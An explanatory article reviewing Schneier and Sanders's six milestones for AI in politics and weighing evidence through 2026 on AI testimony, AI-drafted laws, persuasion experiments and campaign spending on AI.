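# Schneier and Sanders's six milestones for AI in politics

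## The 2023 essay and its six milestones

Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders published the essay *Six Ways That AI Could Change Politics* in *MIT Technology Review* in July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It describes six events, which they call milestones, that would show that artificial intelligence had become an actor in democratic politics. Schneier is a security technologist who has written more than a dozen books and is a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. Sanders is a data scientist who, as a fellow at the center in 2020 and 2021, helped create an online platform for public engagement with the Massachusetts legislature. The two later wrote a book on the subject, *Rewiring Democracy* (2025).

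Schneier and Sanders thought that public debate about AI and democracy lacked imagination because it kept returning to the same few threats: fake images, audio and video of candidates; misinformation from foreign governments; and astroturfing, which means using fake online accounts to give the illusion of popular support. They did not dismiss these dangers, but thought people had raised them first because each had a precedent. People had decades of experience with doctored photographs, the 2016 US presidential election had left them wary of foreign interference, and astroturfing had been growing for years. Schneier and Sanders expected the less familiar changes to be more interesting, and not all of them bad. They thought one could predict these changes by extrapolating fairly directly from what AI tools could already do.

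### What counts as a milestone

Schneier and Sanders say a milestone should be *meaningful*, with significant real-world consequences; *plausible*, or realistically achievable in the foreseeable future; and *observable*, so that people can recognise when it has happened. They then apply these requirements to two obvious candidates and reject both.

The first candidate milestone is AI swaying an election. Schneier and Sanders call election manipulation a legitimate threat, but they think it would very likely fail on observability because election results have too many causes. People were still arguing in 2023 about why Donald Trump had won in 2016, and a surprising result in an election involving AI would be no easier to explain. The 2026 US midterm campaign gives some support to this. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reported that more than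 200 AI-made commercials had appeared by late October, and that their effect on the vote was yet to be seen.

The other reject is an AI that wins office, which fails on plausibility. Here the obstacle is not really technical, since an AI could already imitate a politician's media presence. The authors doubted that voters and the legal establishment would accept a non-human official any time soon. The attempts since then have gone about as they expected:

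- In northern England in 2023, the lawyer Andrew Gray stood as an "AI-powered" candidate, promising to use a piece of software called Polis to guide his work as a member of parliament. He won 99 of about 36,000 votes, according to AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*.
- In Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024, Victor Miller ran for mayor on a promise to let a chatbot govern while he carried out its decisions. Thier (2024), in *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate*, gives the result as 327 votes out of 11,036.
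- In Colombia in March 2026, an AI candidate named Gaitana appeared on ballot papers and won fewer than 3,000 votes, under 2 percent of the total for the Indigenous seat it sought, as Latin America Reports' *Gaitana IA* (2026) records.

The Colombian case is also relevant to the legal half of the prediction. Colombian electoral law does not allow non-humans to register, so two people registered as the formal candidates, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gaitana, a Blue AI Bot, Enters Colombia's Parliamentary Race*. If Gaitana had won, a human would have taken the seat.

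### The six events

Schneier and Sanders divide their list in half. They describe the first three milestones as being on the cusp of reality, with the groundwork already laid:

1. A legislature or government agency accepts testimony or a comment that an AI generated and that someone submitted under the AI's own name.
2. A legislature adopts the first novel amendment to a bill that an AI has written.
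3. Political messages generated by AI score higher in poll testing than the recommendations of campaign consultants.

The other three are "more futuristic", though the authors thought them increasingly conceivable with current or near-future technology:

4. An AI creates a political party with its own platform, and the party attracts human candidates who win elections.
5. An AI autonomously generates profit and makes political campaign contributions.
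6. An AI achieves a coordinated policy outcome across multiple jurisdictions.

The wording of the second milestone is ambiguous, since "written by AI" could describe the bill or the amendment. Schneier and Sanders clearly mean the amendment, because their discussion of this milestone is all about small changes to existing bills and laws.

Some of the conditions keep a milestone from being trivial or unprovable. Schneier and Sanders expected AI to assist a large fraction of all future writing, so a comment drafted by an AI would soon mean very little. Milestone 1 therefore requires the comment to be submitted under the AI's own name, because a governing body that accepts such a comment treats the AI as offering a legitimate perspective in public debate. Milestone 6 requires success in "multiple jurisdictions" because one new law can have many causes, such as a charismatic champion or a change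 in circumstances. They reasoned that an AI's influence would be easier to demonstrate if it succeeded in many places at once.

A documented event can meet all of the conditions in a milestone's wording or only some of them. For instance, a legislator reading out a chatbot's speech as their own would satisfy half of milestone 1.

Schneier and Sanders give no dates or probabilities for the milestones, though they remark that the first "won't take long". They also set no thresholds, so it is unclear how many jurisdictions count as multiple, or whether an AI has to beat the consultants once or regularly. They decline to call the events bad. In their view, a new platform that wins public support is neutral in itself and may lead to good or bad policy. The only practice on the list they criticise is the kind of quiet amendment behind milestone 2, which they say can often be bad for society.

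### Where the list came from

Most of the milestones have precursors in Schneier and Sanders's earlier writing. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier (2021) predicted that AI systems would learn to find and exploit weaknesses in social, economic and political systems. He used "hack" to mean a move that follows a system's rules but subverts their intent, such as exploiting a tax loophole. He thought it would be a long time before an AI could invent new ways to hack a legislature. In *Machine Learning Featurizations for AI Hacking of Political Systems*, Sanders and Schneier (2021) then asked what input such an AI would need.

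Much of their answer concerns how to turn politics into data. One way is to treat a legislature as a network, or graph, written *G* = (*V*, *E*). The nodes *V* are people such as senators, lobbyists and constituents, and the edges *E* are the relationships between them. Each node has numbers describing the person (seniority, for example), each edge has numbers describing the relationship (how often the two communicate), and the graph as a whole has a label, such as whether a bill passed. A model trained on many graphs with known outcomes can predict the label of a new one. A hacker can then add an edge between two people who do not yet talk to each other and run the model again to see whether the outcome the hacker wants has become more likely. If it has, the hacker can encourage the two to work together.

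The other way is to treat politics as a sequence of events, *x*₀ to *x*ₜ, from which a model predicts the outcome at each point. A lobbyist could then ask how likely a bill's sponsor is to withdraw it after a certain phone call before the first hearing. Sanders and Schneier also noted that a model able to generate likely sequences would let an attacker manage a portfolio of attempts across jurisdictions, which is an early version of milestone 6. But they knew of no dataset curated for the purpose, and they wrote that predicting outcomes for whole graphs typically takes thousands of examples. They thought human attackers with some AI assistance were the more viable threat in the near term.

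The 2021 paper is about AI that makes predictions but does not draft text. ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to write and answer in ordinary language), added the ability to draft. In January 2023, Schneier and Sanders published *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy* in *The New York Times*. They argued that AI might replace humans in democratic processes through lobbying sooner than through voting. A system that could analyze political networks could identify the member of Congress with the most leverage over an issue such as corporate taxation, and a chatbot could write the letters and regulatory comments. They imagined a firm using AI to try to place text in every bill moving through Congress, or across all the state legislatures. The newspaper then printed a reply under ChatGPT's name. In a follow-up that February, *We Don't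 Need to Reinvent Our Democracy to Save It from AI*, Schneier and Sanders admitted that their idea had seemed far-fetched in 2021 but said it was getting harder to dismiss.

The central term in *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (March 2023) is *microlegislation*, which the political scientist Amy McKay coined for small pieces of proposed law that serve a narrow interest, sometimes in ways that a reader would not expect. McKay had studied how the US Senate Finance Committee handled the Affordable Care Act in 2009, comparing 564 amendments with the written wishes of 866 groups and with their campaign contributions. A group that gave no money had a predicted 7 percent chance of getting an amendment it had asked for, compared with 26 percent for a group that contributed, according to the University of Exeter's *New research shows "stunning influence" of health lobbyists over US politicians*. McKay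 (2019), in *Buying Amendments?*, argues that money helps most when a single legislator can deliver a private benefit without attracting negative attention. The data are observational, so some of the link may come from groups giving to senators who already agreed with them, although McKay found a stronger effect where legislators had no strong preference.

Schneier and Sanders also concluded from this work that a computer model can predict whether an amendment is likely to pass and how best to get it passed. In the March essay they sketched a system with three parts. A language model, further trained on past amendments and their bills, would draft small changes and estimate whether a human reader would notice that they mattered. An impact assessor would work out what each change was worth to a client. Schneier and Sanders considered this the harder part because it requires translating legal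 text into quantities that an economic model can use. A strategist, built on the kind of network model they had described in 2021, would then plan whom to persuade and how. The system could generate millions of possible amendments and keep the few expected to be most profitable.

They left people the jobs of getting access to legislators and paying for it. They had made the same reservation in January, writing that humans would need to supply the cash "for the foreseeable future". By July they had added milestone 5, in which an AI earns the money itself. This was a noticeable change in six months, although they placed the milestone among the distant three and still expected it to need some humans in the loop. *Just Wait Until Trump Is a Chatbot* (Sanders and Schneier, 2023), an *Atlantic* article from April, had suggested that candidates could use language models to test messages on voters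 individually and at scale. Three months later they developed this idea into milestone 3, in which AI competes with a human consultant.

### The trouble with observability

Schneier and Sanders drop election-swaying from their list because people could not tell that it had happened. They concede that observability is also the greatest challenge for most of the six remaining milestones. A consultant whose message loses to an AI's has little reason to say so, and neither does the campaign. Investigators already struggle to trace the people behind "dark money", political spending whose donors stay hidden, and an AI donor could stay hidden the same way. Milestone 2 may be the hardest to observe, because microlegislation often depends on nobody noticing it. Schneier and Sanders had written in March that the joint work of lobbyists and AI would not be detectable from its output.

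A Brazilian case supports the essay's predictions. *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) describes a 2023 municipal law that ChatGPT wrote. The legislators who voted on it did not know that an AI had written it.

The list is somewhat inconsistent, but less than it first appears. In the Brazilian case, somebody knew the truth all along, and the question was settled once it came out. Milestones 1 to 5 are mostly like this. They depend on who wrote a text, which message scored higher or where a donation came from, and a leak or a boast could establish any of these. Whether AI swung an election is harder to answer, because even the campaign that used the AI does not know, and nobody could find the answer in its files. So there is a reasonable case for rejecting election-swaying while keeping most of the six, though Schneier and Sanders do not make it in these terms.

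Milestone 6 is also a causal claim, and success in many places at once is weaker evidence for it than Schneier and Sanders suggest. US state legislators often copy bills from other states or from model bills that lobbyists have written, as Sanders and Schneier reported in 2025. Similar laws in a dozen states are therefore ordinary, and could easily appear with no AI involved, or with an AI that made little difference.

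Schneier and Sanders reply that people will see some of the milestones indirectly. Politicians may start moving their money en masse to AI-based consultancies, and the public may eventually realise that AI helped movements that swept across states or countries. This would be decent evidence that campaigns had adopted the tools, but not that the tools worked better than consultants, because a campaign might switch simply to save money. The evidence from the 2026 midterms has the same gap. Researchers established that campaigns had spent heavily on AI-generated advertisements by mid-October, and that Republican groups accounted for about 80 percent of the content. Yet after the vote, Amos (2026), in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, was still asking whether any of it had been effective.

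The word "eventually" is also a problem, because the essay's subtitle invites readers to watch for the milestones to know when the new era has arrived. A milestone that people recognise years later doesn't help much with that.

The cases that come to light tend to be those somebody wanted to publicise. Griffiths (2026), in *AI Is Now Running a Super PAC*, could report on an AI-run political spending group in New Hampshire because its founders had openly launched it as AI-run. A lobbyist with a profitable amendment has good reason to keep it secret. For milestones 2, 3 and 5 in particular, "no known case" means only that nobody has found a public record of the event, which may already have happened.

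## AI in lawmaking: testimony, amendments and coordinated policy

### Testimony under an AI's own name

Milestone 1 is the easiest of the three lawmaking milestones to observe, because the AI must be listed as the author on the testimony or comment itself. Its wording requires that an AI generate testimony or a comment, that someone submit it under the AI's name, and that a legislature or agency accept it.

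Schneier and Sanders required the text to carry the AI's name because AI-written text had already reached legislatures by 2023. AI-drafted bills had appeared in Massachusetts and the US House of Representatives, and other legislatures had heard their first AI-written speeches or committee remarks. Schneier and Sanders thought many of these were stunts. The texts were short and had little policy in them, or the legislator had steered the AI with very specific prompts. A human politician also backed each text. When a text is in the AI's name, a legislature has to decide whether it will hear from an AI at all.

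Seven months after the essay, a legislature came close to accepting testimony from an AI. On 7 February 2024, the Republican Policy Committee of the Pennsylvania House of Representatives held a hearing on AI, with three human experts and ChatGPT as witnesses. According to Government Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Testifies at Pennsylvania House Hearing*, ChatGPT opened by giving its name and greeting the committee's members, who then questioned it. The chairman, Joshua Kail, asked how the state could attract manufacturing jobs, and ChatGPT suggested grants, vocational training and support for research. When asked how many US jobs AI would affect within five years, it cited estimates of 20 to 40 percent.

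The hearing partly meets Milestone 1. It satisfies the conditions on authorship, testimony and name, but it was held by a policy committee. In Pennsylvania, a policy committee belongs to a party's caucus, which is the group of all the party's members in the chamber. It can hold hearings and develop the party's positions, but it is not one of the standing committees that consider bills and send them to the full House. The legislators who heard ChatGPT were therefore not acting for the legislature. The hearing was also about AI in general, whereas Schneier and Sanders wrote of "testimony on legislation".

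It is also unclear whether the committee took ChatGPT seriously as a witness. One representative asked it how to steal someone's identity, and another asked who would win the Super Bowl. Kail asked the human experts whether a ChatGPT built in Galileo's time would have said that the Earth was flat, and Madison Gooch of IBM replied that it might, if its training data included that claim. Such questions suit a technology demonstration. The question about manufacturing jobs is closer to what a committee would normally ask a witness and to what Schneier and Sanders meant by a legitimate perspective in public debate.

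The milestone also allows for a comment to a government agency, but it is unclear what counts as "acceptance" there. US agencies invite public comments before they make a rule and generally post the ones they receive. If posting counts as acceptance, anyone could try to meet the milestone by submitting a comment under the name "ChatGPT". If the agency must weigh the comment as a participant's view, the milestone is much harder to meet, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had been met.

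The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would change the rules for such comments. Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana sponsored the bill, H.R. 9643, which revives one from the previous Congress. It was on a House committee's agenda in July 2026, and neither chamber had yet voted on it.

The bill treats the sender of a comment and its author separately. Agencies would have to verify, "to the greatest extent possible", whether a human submitted each electronic comment. The bill also defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance comes primarily from software, including AI. Someone who submitted text copied from ChatGPT would therefore pass the human-sender check, even though the comment was computer-generated. The check would exclude a comment filed by an AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal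 with little human direction).

Neither comment would be illegal. Each agency would have a year to set a policy on posting and considering computer-generated comments, following guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The bill would not change how agencies consider mass comments, meaning near-identical comments from an organised campaign, but it has no equivalent protection for computer-generated ones. An agency could presumably decide to disregard anything written by an AI, which would put milestone 1 out of reach there.

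Much of the AI text that legislatures receive is submitted under human names. In 2023, James Guthrie, an accounting professor at Macquarie University in Sydney, used Google's chatbot Bard to research a submission to an Australian parliamentary inquiry into the big consulting firms. Information Age reported that Bard produced several false scandals. The submission wrongly claimed that KPMG partners had resigned over wage theft at the 7-Eleven chain, and that the liquidators of Probuild, a collapsed construction firm, were suing Deloitte, which had actually been Probuild's administrator. The submission mentioned Bard as a source but carried the names of Guthrie and three colleagues. Deloitte objected, Guthrie apologised to the Senate, and the colleagues made clear that the errors were his.

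Parliaments are poorly placed to catch such errors themselves. In iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'*, Senator Richard Colbeck describes a submission whose AI-generated falsehoods went unnoticed until the accused party complained. By then, parliament had published it under parliamentary privilege, which protects submissions from defamation suits. Richard Pye, the clerk of the Senate, said the text had seemed plausible and that staff did not routinely use tools to detect AI writing. He also warned against automatically dismissing AI-assisted submissions, because AI can help people who would otherwise struggle to write to parliament.

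The problem had grown by 2026. A *Guardian* investigation found at least 39 documents submitted to Australian parliamentarians that misstated scientific research or cited nonexistent references, according to Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026). AI may not have caused all of these errors, since people also misread studies. Downie (2026) noted in *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* that AI-generated fakes even reached a Senate inquiry into misinformation about climate and energy.

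The Australian cases suggest another reason to care whose name is on a submission, one that Schneier and Sanders do not mention. Guthrie had to answer for Bard's text because he had signed it. If the same text had arrived under Bard's name, the consulting firms would have had to find out who sent it before they could hold anyone responsible.

### An amendment written by an AI

Milestone 2 requires a legislature to adopt a novel, AI-written amendment to a bill. "Novel" could mean new wording or a new idea. Requiring a new idea is probably stricter than Schneier and Sanders intended. They thought microlegislation, the small, self-interested changes behind this milestone, suited AI because a person could give the AI a clear directive with a well-defined purpose. On that description, a human sets the goal and the AI works out the text.

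The Brazilian law that Sanders and Schneier wrote about in 2025 is a Porto Alegre city ordinance. Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor, wanted to stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He gave ChatGPT a 49-word prompt and submitted the resulting draft to the council unchanged. The council passed it unanimously in October 2023, and Rosário revealed only after it had taken effect that ChatGPT had written it.

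The Porto Alegre council adopted an ordinance written entirely by an AI. But the ordinance was a separate bill, so it does not meet the condition about an amendment. The distinction matters here. The councillors knew they were voting on a measure about stolen water meters, while Schneier and Sanders were worried about small changes that pass because nobody notices what they do.

Arizona's HB 2394, a law on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of a person), is closer in scale. Alexander Kolodin, the state representative behind the bill, was struggling with the technical language and asked ChatGPT to define a deepfake. He wrote the protections for satire, criticism and art himself. Governor Katie Hobbs signed the bill, including ChatGPT's definition, in May 2024. The definition was the sort of short passage that an amendment might contain, but Kolodin used it in drafting his own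 bill and did not offer it as an amendment.

Milestone 2 is therefore met in part. Porto Alegre is the stronger case on authorship and Arizona on scale, but neither involved an amendment. Schneier and Sanders's discussion also refers to tweaks to "existing laws or bills", and Arizona could reasonably count if that phrase, rather than the milestone's wording, is the test.

AI drafting has become common in the US Congress but has not produced a confirmed case. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* describes an August 2026 Politico investigation into the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn proposals into legal text. Congressional staff and outside groups now send the office drafts written with Claude and ChatGPT. A person who has advised the office on technology told Politico that fixing these drafts takes longer than writing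 them from scratch.

The office received 23,239 requests in the first 13 months of the current Congress, up 5.7 percent from 21,979 in the same period of the previous one, so "swamping" may overstate the increase. The 72 percent rise that Politico cited covers only the first 60 days. If AI is adding to the workload, it seems to do so mainly by making each draft take longer. Warren Burke, the head of the office, told Congress in March that text from outside, whether written by humans or computers, often takes significantly longer to review and revise.

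The errors are relevant to milestone 2. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, said that AI struggles to tell whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Another person described a definition of "state" that covered only the 50 states, which could shut Washington, DC and tribal nations out of a federal programme. A chatbot can make such a change by accident, but a lobbyist could also want it. If AI drafts regularly contain mistakes of this kind, a deliberate one becomes easier to pass off as carelessness.

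Politico reported that no bill voted on by either chamber had turned out to be entirely AI-written. This is weak evidence about amendments, which can be a single sentence in a bill that people wrote. Representative Anna Paulina Luna drew criticism in June 2026 for an amendment summary that Claude had generated, but she said AI had not written the amendment itself. The review process also makes full AI authorship less likely. The office prepared 21,484 amendments in the previous Congress, and an AI draft is no longer entirely AI-written once the office's lawyers have reworked it, whereas Rosário's ordinance went through no such rewriting.

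Researchers in Sweden and Scotland have found a way to look for undisclosed AI writing in motions, which are proposals from members of parliament. For *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) took 1,400 Swedish and 1,400 British motions from before modern chatbots, had a chatbot summarise each one, and then had it write a new motion from the summary. They used the paired human and AI versions to train one detector for Swedish and another for English. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*, the method made only one mistake on a large set of motions from 2021.

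They then applied the Swedish detector to motions filed up to April 2026, leaving out those under 2,000 characters. The shares rose every year:

| Parliamentary year | Motions written with AI assistance | Motions with at least one AI-assisted paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The last figure represents around 300 motions, and no member had disclosed using AI in any of them. Some of the 1.7 percent in the first row may be false alarms, because Swedish members file most motions in the autumn and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. But false alarms at that rate could not explain the later rise.

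Suvanto and colleagues studied only the language of the motions, not whether parliament had approved them or who had thought of the proposals, so the Swedish figures cannot show that milestone 2 has been met. The figures do count against Schneier and Sanders's March 2023 claim that nobody could detect the joint work of lobbyists and AI from its output. Detection works at least when people make little effort to hide their use of AI. But it needs a fair amount of text, so it would not work on an amendment that only changes "and" to "or".

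### One policy outcome in many places

Milestone 6 requires an AI to achieve a policy outcome in a coordinated way across more than one jurisdiction. Schneier and Sanders say that people could give the AI its goal, such as lowering taxes or relaxing a market regulation, and that it could pursue the goal by spreading messages, lobbying, writing legislation or spending money. It is less clear whether a campaign would qualify if people make the decisions and AI writes the letters.

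One such campaign opposed rules proposed by the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles. The rules were meant to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electric models. Opponents used CiviClick, an advocacy platform that helps produce supporters' messages with AI, and the agency received more than 20,000 comments against the rules. In June 2025 its board rejected the proposal 7 to 5.

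The margin was so narrow that the comments needed to change only two votes to decide the outcome. But board members also had other reasons to vote no, such as the cost to households, and nobody knows how they would have voted without the comments. People also chose the target and ran the campaign. The case partly meets milestone 6, since an AI-assisted campaign got the policy outcome its organizers wanted. However, it does not establish that AI achieved the outcome, and it involved only one air-quality agency, while the milestone requires multiple jurisdictions.

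Schneier and Sanders added the multiple-jurisdiction requirement to address this doubt about causes. If a proposal has a one in five chance of passing in each of ten states, and the states decide independently, the probability that all ten pass it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Ten victories would then be very strong evidence that something was helping the proposal pass.

The problem is that this calculation assumes the states' results are independent. Suppose instead there is a one in ten chance that a national mood raises the proposal's chance of passing to 90 percent in every state. The probability of ten victories is then at least 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5 percent, even without a campaign. These numbers are invented, but the two probabilities differ so much that the argument depends almost entirely on whether the states share a cause.

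People in many parts of the United States have objected to data centers because of electricity bills, water use and noise. If voters in a dozen places rejected data centers on the same day, the results could look coordinated even if each community had reacted independently to the same kind of project. An AI system that had campaigned in all twelve places could claim credit for the victories, and the results alone would not disprove that claim.

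In a smaller example, the Swedish study by Suvanto and colleagues found no significant differences in AI use between Swedish and British members of parliament, or between parties. Nobody needed to coordinate these politicians, because the same chatbots had become available to all of them at about the same time.

Counting only the victories can also make AI seem more effective than it is. AI makes it cheap to run a campaign in many places at once, which is why Schneier and Sanders thought it would have an advantage here. But if a type of bill passes one time in ten anyway, and an AI promotes it in 50 states, about five of the bills should pass even if the AI has no effect. A press release about five new state laws would sound impressive, but readers couldn't judge the AI's effect without knowing about the 45 failures.

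Better evidence would come from comparing places where the AI campaigned with similar places where it did not. Ideally the operator would choose the places at random, say 20 of 40 city councils, and announce the list before the votes. A company that sells AI lobbying might have a commercial reason to run such a trial, but a client who wants the policy has reason not to leave half of the councils alone.

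## AI in elections: messages, parties and money

### AI messages against consultants' messages

Milestone 3 requires AI-generated political messaging to score higher in poll testing than what campaign consultants recommend. This is much easier to check than a claim about AI lobbying, because campaigns already run randomised comparisons of messages. A pollster splits a sample of voters into groups at random and shows each group a different wording of a position, except for a control group, which sees nothing or something unrelated. The pollster then asks everyone the same question. Because the groups were chosen at random, any difference in their answers too large for chance to explain should come from the messages.

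Suppose 50 percent of the control group supports a housing plan, compared with 53 percent of the people who read a consultant's message and 56 percent of those who read an AI's. The AI's message leads by 3 points, but with 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 4.4 points, so the two messages may be equally effective. With 5,000 people in each group, the margin falls to about 2 points, and the AI's lead looks fairly secure.

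AI can also produce many drafts for almost nothing, which gives it an advantage unrelated to the quality of its writing. If a campaign tests 20 equally good messages on 1,000 people each, the top message will score about 3 points too high on average, just by luck. A fair contest would test the AI's best message again on new people before comparing it with the consultant's.

Experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022 compared short policy messages by lay writers with messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, two early OpenAI language models. The AI messages were about as persuasive as the human ones, according to *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, a paper from Stanford's Department of Sociology. But in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) pointed out that messages from online crowd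 workers can be poor, and recruited political consultants instead.

Eight consultants wrote 18 messages, each under 200 words, for and against three claims: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote messages of about the same length. In late 2023, 4,955 Americans rated their support for each claim on a 100-point scale, in most cases after reading a message about it. GPT-4's messages were more persuasive than the consultants' by 3.0 points when arguing for the claims and by 2.4 points when arguing against them. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison. In the one they had preregistered, GPT-4 imitated a supporter of the reader's own party, and it led by 4.2 points when arguing for the claims but had no clear lead when arguing against them.

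GPT-4's advantage came from the right-leaning messages. Without the role-play, it led by 4.1 points on rigged elections, 3.4 on deportations and 6.3 on opposing vaccine mandates. GPT-4 and the consultants did not differ significantly on the left-leaning side of each issue, which is the side a Democratic client would pay them to defend. All the consultants were Democrats, so they may just have been bad at defending positions they disagreed with. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues also note that consultants may normally work in teams and over weeks or months.

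A consultant's recommendation may be a lower standard than the 2023 essay implies. Schneier and Sanders assumed that experienced pollsters can anticipate effective messages "pretty well", but Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, found that practitioners do this poorly. They were no better than members of the public at predicting the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Consultants might still write better drafts than the public does, because writing a message is a different skill from predicting whether a finished one will work.

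Higher Ground Labs' *AI and Political Ad Content* (2024) describes a trial that was closer to real campaign work. In August 2024, professional agencies made 15 video and image ads about abortion, using different amounts of AI, and the researchers tested them on 37,867 adults in 11 battleground states. The AI-assisted ads could match the human-made ones but did not do so consistently. Higher Ground Labs invests in Democratic campaign technology, so it had reason to hope for a better result, which makes the mixed finding more credible. Agency staff were still making the ads, so even a clear win would have shown only what consultants can do with AI.

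### Conversations are a different test

AI has a clearer lead in more recent experiments, but these mostly test conversations. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds. The video raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, while four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) had found chatbots only about as persuasive as real campaign ads.

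Better models may explain some of the change. But the chatbots typically wrote 614 words per conversation, which takes more than two minutes to read, so their readers got much more argument than the video's viewers. The experiment also has a direct human comparison only on immigration, because a technical fault left the minimum wage video blank. For the minimum wage, Chen and colleagues had to adapt an estimate from an earlier study.

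*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 text conversations in the largest contest between AI and skilled humans. In the first three of its four experiments, people rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. In most groups of human persuaders, the most persuasive could win up to £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They also chose the policy positions and did about eight hours of paid research.

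| Human persuaders | Shift the humans produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then received about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Much of its advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

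This result limits what we can conclude about milestone 3 from the conversations. In an ordinary message test, both messages are about the same length and nobody waits for a reply, so the AI's speed gives it no advantage. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Campaigns have started to use this format. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes experiments with AI texting to hear from voters and sometimes persuade them. Getting voters to take part is difficult. The 2025 framework study estimated that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but found traditional methods much easier to scale.

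Milestone 3 has been partly met. In a survey test in late 2023, GPT-4's messages outscored those of professional consultants on average, but the consultants had written theirs for researchers, not as recommendations to a campaign. The result would satisfy the milestone's wording if "campaign consultant recommendations" can mean anything a consultant writes. The stricter reading is more useful, because Schneier and Sanders were interested in AI changing the advice that campaigns follow.

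### What campaigns are buying

Schneier and Sanders thought politicians might move their money to AI-based consultancies. So far, existing consultants seem to be adopting AI themselves. The American Association of Political Consultants surveyed 213 of its members in March 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026). Fifty-seven percent said they used AI for work every day, up from 34 percent a year earlier, and about a third named brainstorming for messages or strategy among its most valuable uses. A consultant's recommendation may therefore contain an AI's ideas, which makes the contest between AI and consultants in milestone 3 harder to define.

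Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *How American Political Campaigns Are Using AI*, found at least $17 million in disclosed payments to AI vendors by 523 federal candidates and campaigns since 2020. Much of this went to services other than chatbots. AmplifAI, an automated texting service, received $4.7 million in the 2022 election cycle alone, and that election took place before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI has received only about $50,000 since 2024, from at least 80 federal campaigns and committees, or roughly $600 each.

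The newer spending is growing from a small base. At least 65 federal candidates or committees reported paying Anthropic in 2026, up from almost none in earlier years. In California, Colorado, Massachusetts and Washington, state-level spending on AI in 2026 had already reached about ten times the 2024 total.

These records miss most of what consultants buy. A campaign has to itemise its own payments, but the consultants and media firms it hires do not have to publish detailed accounts of theirs. If a campaign pays a media firm $200,000 to make an ad, the record lists the firm but not any AI video tool it used. Only six federal candidates or committees reported paying ElevenLabs, an AI audio company, for a total of about $1,400. Yet the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted at least 164 ads with AI-generated media, backed by at least $80 million, according to Schneier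 and Sanders.

By mid-October the total had reached $137 million, according to Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report. These larger figures include the cost of showing the ads to voters, so they do not measure spending on AI either.

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, collected websites, emails and posts on X from a dataset of 12,977 US candidates between 2023 and 2025. Their detectors flagged 7.6 percent of the text samples and 6.1 percent of the images as AI-generated. Detection is imperfect, and the image detector matched an earlier study's labels only 78 percent of the time. The researchers found one website that disclosed its use of AI, and no disclosures in a sample of 505 posts with images flagged as AI-generated.

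Gueorguieva and colleagues also compared this content with spending data that Sanders had compiled. Reported spending on AI tools is a poor guide to whether a campaign used AI to write its messages. Of the 129 candidates who reported paying for AI tools, 48 percent had no detectable AI content. Most of the tools they had bought were for outreach or logistics. Candidates can also write with free chatbots, which leaves them no payment to report.

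Campaigns may be adopting AI-generated ads more for their low cost than for their persuasiveness. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republicans described these ads as cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials. Republicans then lost heavily in the midterms. Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads.

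### A party created by an AI

To meet Milestone 4, an AI must create a political party with its own platform, and the party must attract human candidates who win elections. Schneier and Sanders allow the AI to register the party through a human intermediary, such as a consultant or law firm.

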